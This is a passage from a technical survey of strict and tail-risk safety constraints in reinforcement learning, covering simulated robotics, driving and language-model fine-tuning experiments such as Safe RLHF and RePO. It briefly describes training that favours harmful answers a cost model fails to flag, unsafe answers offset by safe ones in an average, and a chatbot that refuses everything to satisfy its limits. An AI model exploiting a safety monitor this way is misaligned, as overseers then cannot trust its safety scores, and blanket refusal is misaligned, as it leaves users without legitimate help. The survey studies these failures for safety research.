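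Strong duality can also hold for chance constraints. Cordiano and colleagues prove it for their exact version. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves it under assumptions about the system and its costs, and notes that an earlier method lost performance by using the conservative step-by-step bound. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates that, for long episodes, the gap between the exact and step-by-step problems is roughly δ times the multiplier. The gap is zero when δ is zero, because allowing no failed steps is the same as allowing no failed episodes.

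Worst-case constraints can break strong duality. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct an example with only two states and two actions in which a duality gap remains even with the best Lagrange multiplier. The environment that is worst for the reward may differ from the one that is worst for the constraint, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines both averages. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a method without multipliers, though they note that a gap doesn't prove that every multiplier-based method must fail.

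*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves a weaker form of strong duality for CVaR under extra conditions, but leaves open whether the full form always holds.

Even with strong duality, the right weights on the constraints may not single out the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Suppose each step at the base earns 1 point and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If the weights are above 1, the best policy is to enter the region with the higher weight and never leave. If they are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If both equal 1, every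 policy scores the same. No fixed set of weights can therefore ensure that training finds a policy that meets the requirement.

They solve this by continuing to adjust the weight on each region's time requirement while the agent is in use. When the agent neglects a region, that region's weight rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent then meets its time requirements in the long run with probability one. This works for tasks like monitoring, where the agent can make up for lost time, but raising a weight after an injury can't undo it.

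*Certifiable Safe RLHF* offers another alternative, a penalty with a fixed weight λ. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, and zero if the average cost is within the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ to R/ε is enough to keep the best policy's average cost from exceeding the limit by more than ε.

### Smooth substitutes and CVaR

Gradient-based training can't use the yes-or-no cost directly, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother function that is never below it. One option is the ramp

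max(0, 1 + β(C − τ))

where β sets the steepness. If the ramp's average is at most δ, the violation rate is too.

The substitute is stricter than the original, and it again depends on how severe each violation is. With τ = 10 and β = 1, a cost of 9 or less counts as 0, a cost of 9.5 as half a violation, and a cost of 1,000 as 991 violations. Policy A's average is 0, but policy B's is 0.991, so B fails a 1% limit even though its true violation rate is 0.1%. Entesari and Fazlyab's other option, e^(β(C − τ)), grows even faster. Even with β = 0.1, one cost of 1,000 counts as about 10⁴³ violations.

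The ramp is closely related to CVaR, as a formula published by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev in 2000 shows:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α }

If we choose a number ν below τ and set β to 1/(τ − ν), the requirement that the ramp's average be at most δ becomes

ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/δ ≤ τ

The left side is the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with δ in place of α. Choosing the most lenient slope is therefore equivalent to requiring the CVaR over the worst fraction δ to be at most τ. B's CVaR over the worst 1% is 100, so B fails at a threshold of 10 for every slope.

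The formula also makes CVaR practical to optimize, because it needs only an ordinary average and one extra number, ν, and avoids sorting every possible episode by cost. Training adjusts the policy and ν together, and the best ν marks where the worst fraction begins. For policy B and the worst 1%, the best ν is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 1/0.01 = 100. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* notes that its version takes more computation than ordinary constrained training, because each adjustment of ν and the multiplier requires a nearly optimal policy for their current values.

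Designers can also avoid multipliers by filtering the training updates. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the ordinary update at each step. If it would bring the model too close to breaking the limit, they make the smallest change to the update that prevents this. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar method. Both methods depend on estimates from samples, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest an extra safety margin for sampling error.

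### Keeping track of the budget

To satisfy a cost limit almost surely, a policy must take into account how much more cost the episode can incur. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds this remaining budget to the state. Each episode starts with a budget of d, and without discounting, each step subtracts its cost. If the budget falls below zero, every later step incurs an infinite penalty. Any policy with a finite average penalty therefore stays within the limit with probability one. Because the budget is an input, one policy can also learn to work with several limits.

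Computers can't train with infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one and prove that the best achievable score approaches the ideal one as the penalty grows. With any finite penalty, however, the almost-sure limit becomes an average again. If the penalty for breaking the limit totals 200 points, breaking it once in 10,000 episodes lowers the average score by only 0.02 points, so taking that risk still improves the score if it raises the average reward by more than that. In one of their simulations, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some of them back, probably because of numerical problems.

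If the number of states and actions is small, a designer can work out the safe actions before training for reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* defines the minimal budget k(s, a) as the least remaining budget with which action a in state s can be safe:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of { damage on the way to s′ + min over next actions a′ of k(s′, a′) }

The formula takes the maximum over possible next states to cover the worst case, and the minimum over the actions that follow because the agent can then act as safely as possible. The algorithm starts with zeros and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. After that, the agent may take any action whose minimal budget is no more than its remaining budget, and ordinary training can choose among these actions for reward. The formula depends only on which next states are possible, not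 on how probable they are.

### Worst cases over reward functions

The methods so far assume that designers know what to count as a cost. Imitation learners often have to infer it from demonstrations, and many reward functions can fit the same behavior.

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treat this as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the reward weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator:

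max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(demonstrator)]

As in Abbeel and Ng's method, μ is the list of feature expectations. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. The learner can always get a score of zero by matching the demonstrator. If the score is above zero, the learner does better than the demonstrator under every allowed reward function.

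This worst case is over the opponent's choice of weights, not over the learner's episodes. A policy's value in the game still depends only on its feature averages, so if cost is one of the features, policies A and B have the same value.

Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik propose a less pessimistic version in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020). They use the demonstrations to estimate how probable each reward function is. They then maximize a mixture of the policy's average performance over these reward functions and its CVaR over the least favorable ones.

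Suppose a demonstrator never crosses a patch of ground. Under 95% of the plausible reward functions, the patch is a harmless shortcut and crossing it gains 1 point. Under the other 5%, crossing it loses 10 points. The average is a gain of 0.45 points, so a learner that maximizes the average takes the shortcut. A learner that considers only the worst 5% of reward functions expects to lose 10 points and goes around. Considering the worst 5% helps when nobody knows whether something is dangerous. But a crash that everyone knows is dangerous and that happens only once in a million episodes still affects each reward function's score only through an average over episodes.

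*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary constrained training belongs to the same family. Under Slater's condition, it is a game in which the opponent chooses the multiplier and raises it whenever the learner exceeds the limit. The paper's general algorithm alternates between searching for the worst objective in a given set and improving the policy against it. For neural networks, the paper proves only that the algorithm approaches a policy that small changes can't improve. In harder problems the two sides can cycle, so the algorithm includes added terms that keep each side close to its previous choice.

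### Objections to strict limits

An almost-sure limit may be impossible to satisfy. Chatbots normally choose each token from a distribution that gives every token some probability, however small. If any harmful answer exists, an unmodified chatbot of this kind will eventually produce it and so violate the limit. Robot policies that add normally distributed noise to their actions have a similar problem. Designers can cut off the least likely actions, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests for robots, but this satisfies the limit only if the cutoff removes all the harmful ones.

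A chance constraint is easier to satisfy because it allows some failures. Cordiano and colleagues show that a system can satisfy one even if it runs forever and its disturbances have no maximum size, provided that the chance of a first failure at each step falls quickly enough. This can happen if the disturbances shrink as the system settles. If large disturbances remain equally likely at every step, the total chance of failure usually approaches 100%.

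Strict limits can also make a system too cautious. A chatbot that refuses every request can satisfy all six limits and be useless. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure limits usually lower the reward, and Sootla and colleagues agree that such a limit is too restrictive for some applications. But the lost reward depends on the task. In the earlier example with a damage limit of 5, the policy that always stopped at 5 earned the same average reward as the erratic one. Some caution also comes from approximations rather than the requirement itself. Cordiano and colleagues' exact count removes the caution caused by counting every unsafe step in a run.

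Rare failures also provide little training data. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, policy B has a 37% chance of never failing. Its measured average, CVaR and maximum cost are then all zero, so B looks better than A on every criterion. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that training with the yes-or-no cost tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. The robots instead learned from a cost that rises smoothly as they approach the edge of the safe region, so that safe episodes also provide information. This requires a measure of how close an episode came to failure, which is easier to define for a drone near a wall than for a conversation.

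The theorems can require enormous amounts of data. The bound in that paper requires about 880 million episodes per update to estimate a failure rate to within 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and even more to estimate the gradient. The bound is loose for rare events, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments don't meet it. Almost-sure limits don't require estimating rates, but they still require discovering every dangerous possibility. With 100 states, 10 actions and a probability of one in a million for the rarest transition, the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* requires about 15 million samples of each state–action pair, or 15 billion in all.

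When the cost comes from a learned model, the limit is only as reliable as that model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparing answers is a poor way to learn whether each one is safe in itself. Ten answers provide 45 pairwise comparisons but only ten labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can dominate training. A safe answer may then get an unsafe score because the other answers were even safer. In one example, an answer told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, and an existing cost model flagged it as unsafe.

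Under an almost-sure limit, the system has to avoid every answer that the cost model flags, so each false alarm rules out a harmless answer. Missed harms are more dangerous. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful but the cost model doesn't flag it, limiting flagged answers to one in a million still allows about one harmful answer in 1,000. Training can make this worse by favoring harmful answers that score well and aren't flagged.

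*Certifiable Safe RLHF* addresses the problem with comparisons by training its cost model on absolute labels. The model agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time, which is far too low to certify a one-in-a-million failure rate. A chance constraint only requires the model to put each answer on the correct side of the threshold. CVaR also depends on how high the worst scores are, and the model usually has the fewest training examples for rare, severe harms.

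## Controlled experiments in simulated control, robotics and driving

Researchers have trained imitators in simulators to find out whether training produces the rare disasters that an objective permits. In a simulator, they can run a policy many times and score every episode. Most of the failures they measured happened in at least one episode in a hundred, so the experiments provide more evidence about ordinary bad episodes than about rare disasters.

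### Five simulated robots

In an early direct test, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, compared learners trained with GAIL, the occupancy-matching method, with their demonstrators on five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Depending on the task, the learner controls an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), a hopping leg (Hopper), a two-legged figure seen from the side that runs (HalfCheetah) or walks (Walker), or a humanoid. The demonstrators were neural networks that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. GAIL learned from 18 to 240 of their episodes.

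Santara and colleagues defined an episode's cost as its true reward with the sign reversed, so lower costs are better. A good humanoid run has a cost of about −10,000. In histograms of 250 episodes each, GAIL's costs for Hopper and Humanoid had heavier tails than the demonstrator's.

Their remedy, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a multiple of CVaR to GAIL's objective, so that training also lowers the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Because the learner doesn't know the true cost, training uses a cost from GAIL's classifier, which measures how unlike the demonstrator's behavior an episode looks. The CVaR term penalizes a high average cost in the worst episodes but sets no limit on it. The researchers chose the term's weight separately for each task, with values ranging from 0.25 to 0.75. The table gives the average true cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

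| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL's worst episodes were much worse than the demonstrator's in four of the five tasks, but better in Walker. RAIL improved on GAIL in every task and did at least as well as the demonstrator in three.

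Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so the worst 10% is about five episodes, and one or two falls can decide the result. For example, three demonstrator episodes and two GAIL episodes that ended almost at once would produce the Walker scores. The table has no margins of error. In Humanoid, though, the gap is too large for a single fall to explain. About 90% of the demonstrator's episodes earned at least 9,840 points, while about 10% of GAIL's earned less than 2,641.

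A failure in one episode out of ten isn't rare, and a learner that fails this often may not match the demonstrator's average either. Its average is worse if its typical episodes are no better than the demonstrator's and its worst ones are much worse. The paper shows average costs only as training curves, in which RAIL improved almost as fast as GAIL and sometimes faster. The curves show no sign that the CVaR term hurt average performance, but the paper doesn't give final averages to confirm this.

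### Matching the demonstrator's own tail

Lacotte and colleagues used the same public GAIL code and did not find such poor tails. This didn't surprise them, because the MuJoCo tasks are deterministic and episodes differ only because of the policy's random choices. They also found an apparent error in one of RAIL's gradient formulas and corrected it in their own version.

Risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL) aims to minimize average cost while keeping the learner's CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's. RAIL instead compares the learner's tail with the demonstrator's average behavior, so it does not account for how much risk the demonstrator took. As in GAIL, a classifier replaces the unknown cost.

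Lacotte and colleagues added noise to make the tasks risky. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. In their version, one of the two pushes has a 20% chance of taking a random strength between zero and eight times the normal one. In Pendulum, the noise sometimes multiplies the agent's torque. In Hopper and Walker, it changes the costs but not the movements.

They trained each method on 100 demonstrations, repeated the training with ten random seeds, and scored each policy on 300 episodes. Their CVaR covers the worst 30% of episodes. That leaves 90 episodes in the tail instead of five, but a tail this wide is even less informative about rare events. Lower costs are again better.

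| Task | Average cost: GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL | Worst 30%: GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −296 | −315 | −319 | −109 | −163 | −208 |
| Pendulum | 907 | 1,150 | 908 | 1,495 | 1,527 | 1,419 |
| Hopper | −5,428 | −5,638 | −5,622 | −4,913 | −5,141 | −5,202 |
| Walker | −6,542 | −6,894 | −6,921 | −5,341 | −6,012 | −6,111 |

RS-GAIL had the best tail in all four tasks, and its average was about the same as GAIL's or better. Its tail improvement over GAIL was larger than the margins of error in CartPole and Walker but not in Hopper or Pendulum. RAIL's average in Pendulum was clearly worse than GAIL's.

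None of these policies met the requirement RS-GAIL is built around. The demonstrator's worst 30% averaged −294 in CartPole, −5,590 in Hopper and −6,440 in Walker, all better than RS-GAIL's. In Pendulum the demonstrator's figure was 401, and no method came near it. Lacotte and colleagues also reported results for the ten best of the last 100 policies from each run, and by that measure RS-GAIL narrowly matched the demonstrator's tail in Hopper and Walker. But they chose those ten policies by the same score they reported, which makes the results look better than a typical policy's.

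### Restricting actions with a safety layer

A different approach rules out dangerous actions before the learner can take them. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) applies this to highway driving. An action counts as safe only if the car can still avoid a collision afterwards, whatever other drivers do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. This constraint must hold almost surely at every moment of every drive.

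At each step the system works as follows:

1. A neural network proposes an action, which consists of a forward and a sideways acceleration.
2. The system divides the range of possible accelerations into a grid of boxes. For an action in each box, it computes whether emergency braking or an evasive maneuver would still keep the car clear of everywhere that other vehicles could be.
3. It extends each result to the whole box. Suppose the action at the center leaves a clearance of 2 meters, and changing the action by one unit can reduce the clearance by at most 4 meters. Every action within half a unit of the center is then safe too.
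4. If the proposed action lies in a safe box, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer moves it to the corresponding place in the nearest safe box.
5. The system stores a safe emergency maneuver for the following steps. If it finds no safe box at the next step, it carries out the stored maneuver.

If the car has a safe action at the start, the last step ensures that it will always have one. The layer also has a formula for the probability of each final action, so GAIL can train the network with the layer in place.

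Geiger and Straehle prove that the car could be a much worse imitator if the layer is added after training instead of being included in it, although adding it afterwards would be much easier and just as safe. If the trained system's occupancy measure is within ε of the demonstrator's, training with the layer keeps the total error over T steps to at most 2εT times the largest cost of a step. When the layer is added afterwards, the error can grow with T².

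In one example, a car follows another at a constant distance. Because of a small learning error, the imitator occasionally drifts toward an unsafe position, from which it has learned to recover. A safety layer added after training blocks that position and leaves only one way out, onto the side strip. The imitator never encountered the side strip in training, so it stays there for the rest of the drive. If the drift starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each of 100 steps, the unfiltered imitator averages about 0.2 steps away from the demonstrated path, while the filtered one averages nearly 5 steps stuck on the side strip. An imitator trained with the safety layer would have learned to avoid the side strip or to get off it.

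Geiger and Straehle tested the system on highD, a collection of car trajectories that drones recorded above highways. They used a section with about 1,500 trajectories and replaced one car at a time with the imitator, while the other cars followed their recorded paths. The table shows the results for the simpler of two network types. Displacement error is the average distance between the imitator and the human driver over four seconds.

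| Method | Crashed or left the road | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 13% | 0.47 |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 22% | 0.48 |
| GAIL, safety layer added after training | 0% | 0.60 |
| Safety layer during training (two versions) | 0% | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The layer eliminated crashes but increased the displacement error by about 25% with one network type and about 30% with the other. The penalty didn't help with either network, possibly because the dataset is small. (The paper also calls the penalty method RAIL, but this RAIL is reward-augmented imitation learning and has no CVaR term.) Training with the layer was only slightly better than adding it after training, but the theorem concerns the worst case over all environments, and four seconds may be too short for errors to build up.

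Zero crashes in this test would be weak evidence of safety without the proof. Even if all 1,500 trajectories had been test drives, the rule of three would support only an upper bound of 1 in 500 on the crash rate. The proof covers much rarer events, but only under its assumptions. Geiger and Straehle removed cars once they were behind the imitator, reasoning that the imitator wouldn't be to blame if one hit it, and they excluded drives that began in an unsafe state. They proved the guarantee in this setting for one of the two versions and expect that it can be extended to the other. The grid also becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions, as they do for a robot with many joints.

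### Driving scenarios ranked by difficulty

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving taxi company Waymo asked whether a safety reward could fix imitation's mistakes in dangerous traffic. They trained simulated cars on more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving, cut into ten-second scenarios. Their method, BC-SAC, maximizes a weighted sum of average reward and the log-likelihood of the recorded human actions. The reward is zero if the car stays at least a meter from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and falls as it gets closer. In their tests, this gradual penalty worked better than a fixed penalty for each collision or departure from the road.

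A separate classifier ranked scenarios by how likely the company's own planning software was to have a collision or near miss in a re-simulation. The table shows how often each method hit something or left the road after training on the hardest 10% of scenarios. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that uses the simulator's known vehicle physics, and SAC is reinforcement learning without imitation. Route progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the human's.

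| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenarios | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

(The test set for all scenarios comes from a different period than the difficult ones, which is why some methods fail more often on it than on the hardest 10%.)

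On the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than the best imitation method. Over all scenarios, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered about nine percentage points less of the route than MGAIL. Its reward had no term for progress along the route, and Lu and colleagues found that adding a small one recovered much of the lost progress without greatly increasing failures.

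BC-SAC doesn't limit how badly the worst episodes can go, because both parts of its objective are averages. Its advantage comes from an explicit penalty for collisions. The choice of training scenarios mattered about as much. Training behavior cloning on the hardest 10% of scenarios instead of all of them cut its failure rate on the hardest 1% from 9.74% to 5.79%, and the same change cut MGAIL's from 7.28% to 4.21%. Selecting hard scenarios changes which average the learner matches, much as CVaR gives weight only to the worst episodes. Training behavior cloning on only the hardest 1% raised its failure rate there to 7.66%, probably because it had a tenth as much data.

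The study recorded failures without weighing their severity, so a light scrape and a fatal crash each count as one. The failure rates are also far higher than any company could accept on a road, since 2.81% of ten-second scenarios is about one failure every six minutes of driving.

Some of these failures are probably artifacts of the simulation, because the other cars and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react. The researchers attributed 15 of 40 sampled BC-SAC failures to another road user hitting the car after it left the recorded path, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. A real driver would often have braked, so the simulation may understate BC-SAC's advantage. But a car that slows down unexpectedly can also cause a rear-end collision in real traffic, and replayed traffic can't show how often that would happen.

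### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "find an apple", and chooses a robot's movements. Most of these models learn by imitation. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Lagrange multipliers to fine-tune one under constraints on expected cost.

Safety-CHORES is a set of simulated household tasks that draws on 150,000 generated indoor scenes. The scenes contain five kinds of hazard. A robot can get stuck in a tight corner, hit something it saw earlier but no longer sees, damage fragile objects near the one it is picking up, knock down something balanced on an edge, or touch dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. The comparison method, FLaRe, uses reinforcement learning to improve task success without a safety constraint.

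| Task | FLaRe: success | Average cost | SafeVLA: success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.1 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5% | 43.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

The total of the three average costs fell by 84%, and success rose slightly in every task, so the constraint did not visibly reduce average performance. Optimizing for success alone did reduce safety. One model trained only by imitation had an average cost of 14.0 in the combined task, less than a third of FLaRe's, though it succeeded only 14% of the time.

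Zhang and colleagues also report that their training eliminated high-risk actions and greatly reduced the severity of unsafe incidents. The constraint limits only averages, so it doesn't require either result. Each violation counts as 1 whether the robot bumps into a wall or knocks a knife off a counter, so even an accurate total wouldn't measure harm.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticize SafeVLA for enforcing safety only in expectation and use a value based on the worst moment of an episode instead:

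V(s) = max over policies of min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ)

Here ℓ is a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the required minimum, and is negative when the robot violates the constraint. If V(s) is negative, every policy starting from state s eventually violates the constraint. A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate the value of each action. Training improves only the task reward in states where the critic's estimate indicates that the robot's current action is safe, and only safety in all other states. The final policy runs without the critic.

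This removes the trade-off between reward and cost in states that the critic considers safe, but training still uses averages. The critic's update takes the worst moment over time, but averages over the random states that may follow an action. Suppose an action leads to a crash once in 1,000 times, with a value of −1 if it does and +1 if it doesn't. The average is 0.998, so the critic would rate the action as safe. The strength of the safety training also depends on the average cost per episode.

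Tayal and Nambi compared the two methods in five simulated settings, with 200 test episodes each. They judged each episode separately, counting it as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation.

| Setting | SafeVLA: safe success | Average cost | ShieldVLA: safe success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 22% | 2.7 | 32% | 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
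| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 59% | 1.8 | 68% | 1.4 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 34% | 9.0 | 49% | 5.5 |
| Robot arm | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.5 |

ShieldVLA was better on both measures in every setting. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in its table average about 47%. The stricter definition of success counts failed episodes that an average cost can hide. Even with ShieldVLA, 32% to 68% of episodes ended in a violation or without reaching the goal.

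The safety margins came from a vision-language model that rated camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was. Replacing these ratings with a yes-or-no collision signal lowered the wheeled robot's average cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but also lowered its safe success from 54% to 31%. The researchers suggest that the critic marked too many states as unsafe because it had no warning before a collision. They also acknowledge that the method needs enough experience near the boundary of safety, which is hard to get if unsafe events are very rare.

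### Filtering a finished policy

Retraining a large robot model is expensive, so some researchers leave the model unchanged and filter its actions as it runs. Tayal and Nambi included one such filter, VisionCBF, in their comparison. In Safety-CHORES navigation, it had a lower average cost than ShieldVLA (1.2 against 1.4), but only 24% of its episodes were safe successes, compared with 45% for the model without any safety training. With the wheeled robot, however, the filter raised safe success from 30% to 38%.

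*VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that adds explicit physical constraints to a finished model's actions. The paper argues that reinforcement learning usually makes safety a soft goal and provides no mechanism for enforcing a boundary when the robot acts. In simulated manipulation tasks, it reports that AEGIS improved the rate of obstacle avoidance by 59% and task success by 17%. Avoiding a collision can help a robot finish its task, so a filter doesn't have to reduce average performance.

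A filter that checks only the next movement can still lead a robot into a dead end. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if no other rewards or costs matter, the ideal rule scores each action by multiplying its probability under the original policy by the chance of completing the task safely afterwards. Suppose the policy gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but their chances of safe completion are 10% and 80%. The scores are 0.06 and 0.24, so the second action is better.

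Geiger and Straehle's layer requires only that some emergency maneuver exist, whereas Nguyen and colleagues try to estimate the chance that the unchanged policy will find a safe way to finish. Computing this chance exactly while the robot moves would take too long, so their filter compares a few candidate actions using approximate scores, and only when an alarm suggests that the policy's choice should be rechecked.

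Across six Safety-CHORES settings, the filter lowered average cost by 1.9% to 57.5%. The success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's, and average episode length changed by less than one step. In one navigation episode selected as an illustration, the original policy failed with a cost of 23, while the paper's filter reached the goal with a cost of 11. A filter that checked only the next movement had the lowest cost, 3, but it stopped before reaching the goal.

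These improvements are in the mean, and the theory gives no guarantee when the alarm isn't triggered. If the original policy picks an action that leads to a dead end and the alarm misses it, the filter never compares the alternatives. A flaw that occurs once in a million episodes and doesn't trigger the alarm would therefore remain.

### What a simulator leaves out

All these results come from simulation, though some of the simulations used scenes or other drivers' movements from real recordings. Tayal and Nambi name trials on physical robots as the next step, and Santara and colleagues also left them for later. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that such trials take time, equipment and often a person to supervise and reset the robot, and that a failure can damage objects or leave the robot unable to continue.

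Simulators make it cheap to compare policies under identical conditions. They can also create dangerous situations on purpose, as Safety-CHORES does, so that researchers don't have to wait for them. But this changes how often the situations occur. The overall failure rate is

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

where the sum covers every kind of situation that the robot may face. A simulation can estimate the second factor for the situations its designers include, but how often a real robot meets each one has to come from the world. If a robot drops a wet glass half the time and meets one in every 10,000 tasks, wet glasses cause one failure in 20,000 tasks. If it actually meets one in every 1,000, they cause ten times as many. More simulated episodes don't reveal which figure is right.

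Situations missing from the simulator don't affect the estimate, however common or harmful they are. The original MuJoCo tasks, for example, never include a worn joint or a slippery floor unless someone adds one. Gao and colleagues point out that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with other objects uncertain. A simulator has to assign values to these properties, and a policy can look reliable because the assigned values vary less than the real ones.

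Learned simulators reduce the work of building scenes but have a similar gap. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot models under safety constraints, using costs that a video model predicts for the robot's future. The policy can practice without physical collisions, but the constraint is only as reliable as the video model's predictions, which may be poor for accidents that model has rarely seen.

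## Controlled experiments in language model fine-tuning

Chatbots are easier to test at scale than robots because researchers can send a model a thousand prompts and have another model score every answer. Most experiments with tail limits on chatbots start from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that limits the average harm of a model's answers, and replace that average limit with a tail limit. They use small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the failures they measure usually occur in at least a few percent of answers.

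### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, a rater choosing between a useful but dangerous answer and a polite refusal must weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. Josef Dai and colleagues avoided this in *Safe RLHF* (2023) by asking raters which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The helpfulness choices train a reward model, and the harm choices train a cost model.

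Raters also label each answer as safe or unsafe. Training treats the label as another comparison, against an imaginary answer with a cost of zero. This pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

The last stage of training maximizes the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, while requiring the average cost over all prompts and answers to be at most zero. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint.

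Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, start with the strict requirement that every possible answer to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. They say this problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so they limit the average cost instead, as many earlier researchers did. Their contribution is to enforce the average limit by training two models instead of Safe RLHF's three.

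### Penalizing every unsafe answer

A model that answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5 passes Safe RLHF's limit, because the average is −2.5. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* proposes a method, RePO, that removes this "safety compensation" by replacing negative costs with zero before taking the average:

penalty = λ × E[max(C, 0)]

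In the example, the two terms are 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 is above zero, so the model fails. The average can be zero only if the model gives unsafe answers with probability zero, so in theory RePO limits every answer.

In each training batch, RePO updates the model on safe answers for helpfulness alone. On unsafe answers, it updates for helpfulness minus λ times the cost. The weight λ grows with the average violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

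The cap turns the limit on every answer back into a trade-off between averages, as the finite penalties in *Sauté RL* do. The algorithm also divides the update from unsafe answers by 1 + λ to keep it on the same scale as the update from safe answers. One unsafe answer therefore has roughly as much influence as one safe answer, however large λ becomes. If a batch has one unsafe answer and 999 safe ones, nearly all of the update concerns helpfulness.

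The table shows the results for two starting models. The cost model from Safe RLHF supplied both the training signal and the safety ratings.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers rated safe | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
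| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

With Llama, Safe RLHF kept its average cost well below the limit, but 23% of its answers were unsafe. This shows that training can produce a model whose safe answers offset its unsafe ones in the average, as the objective permits. It's harder to tell how much RePO's different penalty helped, because RePO also reached a much lower average cost. Safe RLHF might have done as well with a stricter limit on the average.

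The averages are closer for Alpaca, and RePO still cut the unsafe share from 9.4% to 3.9%. However, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca seems to be the one its developers released, so it may differ from the RePO version in other ways.

Another experiment in the same paper shows the difference between the two limits more clearly. The researchers started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make the model safer because it already met that limit. Training the same model with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

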